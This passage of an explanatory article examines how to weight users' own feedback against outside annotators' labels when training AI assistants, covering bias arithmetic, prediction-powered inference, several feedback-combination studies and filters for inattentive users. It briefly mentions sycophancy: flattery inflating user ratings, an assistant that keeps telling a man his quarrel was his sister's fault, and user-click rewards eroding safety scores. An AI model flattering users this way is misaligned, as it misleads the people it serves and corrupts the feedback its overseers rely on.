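The calculation assumes that her reports are right on average and that her errors are unrelated to the outsiders'. The next table keeps the weights at 0.55 and 0.45 and drops those assumptions one at a time.

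| What changes | Her two reports alone | 25 outsiders alone | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 2.41 | 1.09 |
| Flattery raises her reports by 1 point | 3 | 2.41 | 0.65 |
| Flattery raises her reports by 3 points | 11 | 2.41 | 1.59 |
| Flattery makes her 1 point too high and the outsiders 1.5 too high | 3 | 2.41 | 2.14 |
| Her errors and the panel's have a correlation of 0.5 | 2 | 2.41 | 1.23 |
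| Her own two errors have a correlation of 0.5 | 3 | 2.41 | 1.40 |

A little flattery makes the average more accurate, because she is now too generous and the outsiders are still too harsh, but a developer can't count on that luck. If flattery works on everyone, both sources err in the same direction and combining them hardly helps. Even unlimited reports from both couldn't bring the error below 1, the square of the smaller bias.

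Correlation between her noise and the panel's does little harm, since averaging has already removed most of the panel's noise. An error shared by her own two reports matters more, for example if she gave both in the same bad mood. Asking her on two different days would help.

### Finding out how far off the outsiders are

In practice the developer doesn't know the panel's bias and can't infer it from a single report per user. Across many users like this woman, the average squared gap between one report and the outside panel would be 6.41, with 4 from the users' noise, 0.16 from the panel's noise and 2.25 from the panel's bias. An unbiased panel and much noisier users could produce the same 6.41.

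This ambiguity also occurs in real data. In the customer-service chats that Labat and colleagues studied, outsiders agreed far better with one another than with the participants. This could be because the outsiders share a bias or because the participants labelled their own feelings carelessly. A second round of self-labels would have helped to distinguish these explanations. In the example, half the average squared difference between a user's two reports is 4. This is the users' noise, which the developer can subtract to find the bias.

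If outsiders' labels are too low by the same amount for every user, the developer can correct them. A statistical method called prediction-powered inference does this by averaging the outsiders' labels, then adding the average gap between users' own reports and outsiders' labels on a small set that has both. With one report from each of 100 users, the developer would estimate the gap of 1.5 well enough to cut the error for the next user from 2.41 to about 0.20, before that user has reported anything. But if outsiders' labels are 1.5 too low for half of the users and 1.5 too high for the rest, the average gap is zero, so the correction does nothing and only the user's own reports help.

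*ABC-Align* (2026) applies this method to training language models, with cheap labels that come from another model instead of people. It likewise notes that collecting more of these labels doesn't average out their bias. It also cites a 2025 proof that if the judge supplying the cheap labels is no more accurate than the model it judges, no unbiased correction can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, however many cheap labels there are.

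Trusted labels may help more if the developer chooses carefully where to collect them. *RLTHF* (2025) used an AI model to label preference pairs, then added human labels for a targeted 6% of Anthropic's early data and 7% of a set of summaries. In comparisons judged by an LLM, models trained on the result beat models trained with the same number of human labels placed at random, and also beat models trained on human labels throughout. The researchers credit their selection of cleaner training data, so some of the gain may come from leaving out bad labels rather than from choosing where to add human ones.

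### Has anyone trained on both kinds of label?

The obvious experiment is to have users and outside annotators label the same answers, train one model on each set of labels and a third on both, and test all three against what users say. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this, and the closest work is about sarcasm and emotion.

Jang and Frassinelli (2024), in *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, had 188 people type replies to imaginary situations, such as a friend giving them a watering can when they own no plants. The writers then rated how sarcastic each of their 7,040 replies was, and 872 other people also rated the replies, four to six per reply. The researchers trained three language models on each kind of label. The table gives F-scores, where 1 is perfect.

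| Model | Trained and tested on writers' labels | Trained and tested on outsiders' labels | Trained on writers' labels, tested on tweets | Trained on outsiders' labels, tested on tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| RoBERTa | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| DeBERTa | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.52 |

The outsiders' labels were easier to learn. This doesn't show that they were more accurate, because each model in the first two columns was tested only on the kind of label it was trained on. Outsiders judge from the text, which is also what a model uses to make its predictions. Having several raters per reply also presumably produced smoother labels than having one writer.

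The tweets are a better test because their writers labelled them themselves. Models trained on writers' labels did no better on the tweets than models trained on outsiders' labels, though they should have if writers' labels taught something about intention that outsiders' labels miss. But all the scores are close to what guessing would give on evenly split data, so neither kind of training carried over well from chats with Steve to Twitter. Since the data set is public, anyone could run the missing test and score both kinds of model on the writers' own labels.

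In *What You Feel Is Not What They See*, El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost (2026) trained models on part of a collection of podcast clips that outsiders had labelled. They then trained them further on 2,411 clips of acted conversations that the speakers had labelled themselves after watching the recordings. They tested how well the models predicted how positive or negative other people had felt during 273 unscripted monologues. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the speaker, and 0 means none.

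| Model | Outsiders' labels only | Outsiders' labels, then self-reports |
|---|---|---|
| WavLM (sound) | 0.258 | 0.040 |
| Longformer (text) | 0.317 | 0.342 |
| ModernBERT (text) | 0.305 | 0.268 |

Adding self-reports slightly helped one model and hurt the other two, one of them badly. El-Tawil and colleagues attribute this to the use of acted speech, which may not carry over to natural speech. The experiment therefore changed both the setting and who did the judging, so it can't show how useful self-reports are when the material stays the same.

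The researchers had a language model rate how personally significant each monologue was to the speaker. The same model was also the best at predicting positive or negative feeling in the most significant monologues, without any training on self-reports. It scored 0.8 on those and close to zero on the least significant ones. Using one model for both tasks is a slight weakness, but two of the trained text models did about as well on the most significant monologues. If this holds elsewhere, outsiders may be a decent guide when people talk openly about what matters to them. None of the models could tell how calm or excited the speakers had felt, whatever labels they were trained on.

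### Corrections together with an imperfect reward

Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, combine corrections with a scoring rule that the designer writes by hand and knows to be rough. A rule for a self-driving car might penalise crashes and leave out everything else. Their method, ICoPro, repeats three steps:

1. The software plays the game or drives the simulated car, and a labeller reviews short stretches of what it did. The labeller can pick a moment and show a better action, or leave the stretch alone if it was fine.
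2. The software trains on all the corrections so far, until it usually chooses the labeller's actions.
3. It then trains on the designer's scoring rule while continuing to train on the corrections. For moments that nobody labelled, it also uses its own current choices as provisional labels, which keeps the training steady.

The labeller doesn't have to be the person the system serves, so ICoPro is an example of corrections that an outsider could make. It learns from them with the penalty

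max over a [Q(s, a) + margin(a)] − Q(s, a\*)

Q(s, a) is the software's estimate of how well things will go if it takes action a in situation s, and a\* is the labeller's action. The margin is zero for a\* and a fixed amount for every other action. Suppose the margin is 1 and Q is 4 for accelerating and 3 for braking, but the labeller braked. The penalty is (4 + 1) − 3 = 2. It reaches zero once Q for braking is at least 1 higher than Q for accelerating.

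Jiang and colleagues let the labeller correct at most 1% of moments. On seven of the harder Atari games, each with a larger and a smaller number of corrections, the combination beat both the scoring rule alone and corrections alone in 12 of 14 cases. These are some of the scores with the larger number:

| Game | Scoring rule only | Corrections only (better of two methods) | Both | The labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
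| Boxing | 2 | 25 | 62 | 66 |
| Frostbite | 2,766 | 3,410 | 4,818 | 5,648 |
| Hero | 19,414 | 14,289 | 23,344 | 26,866 |
| Alien | 1,320 | 2,360 | 2,360 | 2,909 |

The one clear loss was Hero with fewer corrections, where the combination scored 17,863, less than the scoring rule managed by itself.

According to Jiang and colleagues, the gains arise because the two sources tend to be wrong in different situations, as in the woman's example, so each can make up for the other's mistakes. The Atari results are weak evidence for this because the labeller in those tests was another program, which had learned from the same scoring rule as the software it corrected. It played better but had been trained toward the same goal, so its corrections probably sped up learning more than they fixed a mistaken aim.

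The driving tests are closer to the real problem, because their simulated labeller had learned from a different rule. A small test also used real human corrections, 500 per task. With a rule that only penalised crashes, the car learned to overtake at high speed and crashed in 22% of runs, compared with 41% for a car that only imitated the corrections. In Pong, the software learned to hit the ball with the broad part of the paddle, as people do, rather than the corner.

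### Several kinds of feedback from one person

Other robotics researchers keep a single judge and mix the forms of feedback. The standard way to do this is to multiply probabilities:

P(θ | all feedback) ∝ P(demonstrations | θ) × P(corrections | θ) × P(comparisons | θ) × P(θ)

θ is again what the person cares about. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a family of methods built this way, which also take in rankings and numerical ratings. One of them combined ratings with comparisons to learn how people wanted a powered leg brace to walk. The software picks whichever question should tell it most about θ, because wearing the brace through hundreds of trial walks would be exhausting.

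*Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Mehta and Losey, 2022) describes a method that does not need a list of features. The software makes slightly altered copies of the path a person demonstrated and trains neural networks to score the original above the copies. It also turns corrections and rankings into comparisons, so one scoring model can learn from all three kinds of input.

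To keep the comparison fair, a simulated robot received six pieces of feedback in every case. Two demonstrations, two corrections and two rankings gave better paths than six of any one kind or three each of two kinds. Corrections alone did better than demonstrations alone, because the robot could update after each correction and the person could then correct what was still wrong. In a study with 15 people, the robot that learned from all three kinds came closer to the intended task than robots using older methods, but those methods differed in more than their mix of feedback. Participants also didn't find the new robot easier to teach or rate its flexibility much higher.

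*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) has a theorem about when such mixing should help. It compares sources of data by how many reward functions each would leave possible. If each of two sources can rule out reward functions that the other can't, the two together leave fewer possibilities than either alone. But most sources seem to leave similar reward functions possible when they all come from the same setting, so the paper suggests using data from more than one. Ten more judgements about the same condolence letter, in whatever form, might never show whether the woman dislikes religious phrases or was thinking of her colleague, but a letter to a churchgoing aunt could.

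### Checking users' feedback before training on it

Some developers use outside judgement only to decide which user feedback to trust. Peng and colleagues did this when they overruled users who had complained about justified refusals. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, check the users instead of their individual judgements. Chatbots sometimes show a user two answers and ask which is better, and a user in a hurry may click at random. Cai and Li propose taking the two answers from different models, one stronger than the other. If careful judges prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η prefers it with probability

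½ + η(μ − ½)

If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 37 times in 50, while a user with an attentiveness (η) of 0.2 picks it about 27 times. The software estimates each user's η from these choices, without reading the answers, and the developer trains only on data from users with high estimates.

In tests with 400 simulated users, dropping the least attentive fifth of them raised the trained model's win rate over the original from 63% to 67% in one setting and from 67% to 68% in the least favourable one. When both answers came from the same model, this filter had no information to use and didn't help.

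The method takes μ from outsiders, since Cai and Li suggest having engineers or language experts label a few dozen examples. It also assumes that μ is the same for everyone. A user who pays close attention but honestly prefers the weaker model's plainer style would look careless, and the filter would throw out their votes. The simulation couldn't reveal this problem, because its attentive users all copied the same reward model. (Cai and Li suggest grouping users when tastes differ, which would help if the groups are large enough.)

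Han and colleagues left Meta's heart data largely unfiltered and gave each reward its own prompts during training. The annotators' safety reward scored answers to deliberately provocative requests, while the heart reward scored answers to ordinary users' messages. The model's safety scores still fell despite this sensible division, and by similar amounts at both weights given to the heart reward. OpenAI's mix of rewards for GPT-4o had also included other signals that were supposed to limit the influence of users' clicks.

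### Who decides when they disagree?

In the woman's example, the right answer was assumed to be her own settled judgement. That is reasonable for the tone of her letter. But whether an airline cancelled a booking doesn't depend on her true rating, and can't be established by weighting opinions.

One rule is to let the user decide within set limits. This works best when the user has a long history and the question is a matter of taste, as with the woman and the bicycle story, where nobody should outvote her. It does badly for new users, even on matters of taste, because a single report has an expected error of 4, compared with 2.41 for the outsiders' average. It also fails when the harm stays within the limits, as with the man whose assistant keeps telling him that the quarrel was his sister's fault. Outsiders are still needed to set the limits.

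The opposite rule lets outsiders set the defaults and users adjust them. This suits new users, questions of fact and risks to other people. It fails people who rarely correct anything, because they keep the outsiders' bias indefinitely. It also fails when the settings don't cover what the user cares about. For example, an assistant with sliders only for length and warmth gives the woman no way to say that her colleague isn't religious.

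For matters of taste, a developer can combine the user's reports with the outsiders' labels. The best weight on the woman's own reports is 0.38 when she has given one, 0.55 when she has given two, and 0.86 when she has given ten. So the system can start from the outsiders' default and give her reports more weight as she uses it, provided flattery isn't making them drift.

A third option is for the system to ask. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) describes Alice, who asks for avocado toast but nearly always ends up eating cake. Perhaps she says toast to impress her friends, or she wants to eat better but gives in. A system will be confident that she wants toast if it learns from her words, or cake if it learns from her behaviour.

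Multiplying the probabilities from corrections and outside labels can give absurd results when the two strongly disagree. Suppose each source gives about 99% to a different option, 1% to crackers, and 1 in 100,000 to the other source's top option. After the products are rescaled to sum to 1, crackers have a probability of about 83%, although each source gave them only 1%.

Averaging the two sources can produce a choice that neither supports. In another of their examples, an assistant can book Alice a flight for $1 that takes nine hours, $2 for five hours, $6 for two hours or $9 for one hour. She said she wanted the shortest, but she has usually bought the cheapest. An average that weighs dollars and hours equally picks the five-hour flight, which is neither. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant treat all four flights as possibly the one she wants and ask before booking.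 Until then, it can take steps that it can undo, such as comparing fares. Where both sources agree, it goes ahead without asking.

That last part is also the weakness, because the assistant won't ask about a mistake that both sources share, such as a false but touching memory in a draft that the woman and the annotators both like. The researchers tested their methods only in a toy environment, so they didn't measure how often people would put up with being asked.

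The assistant could end up asking very often. Suppose it asks whenever the woman's latest rating and the outsiders' average differ by more than 2 points, and the errors follow a bell curve. If the outsiders are 1.5 points off, it would ask about 45% of the time. Even if they had no bias, noise alone would make it ask 33% of the time. Waiting until it can average four of her ratings would cut these false alarms to about 6%, and it would still ask about a third of the time when the outsiders are 1.5 points off.
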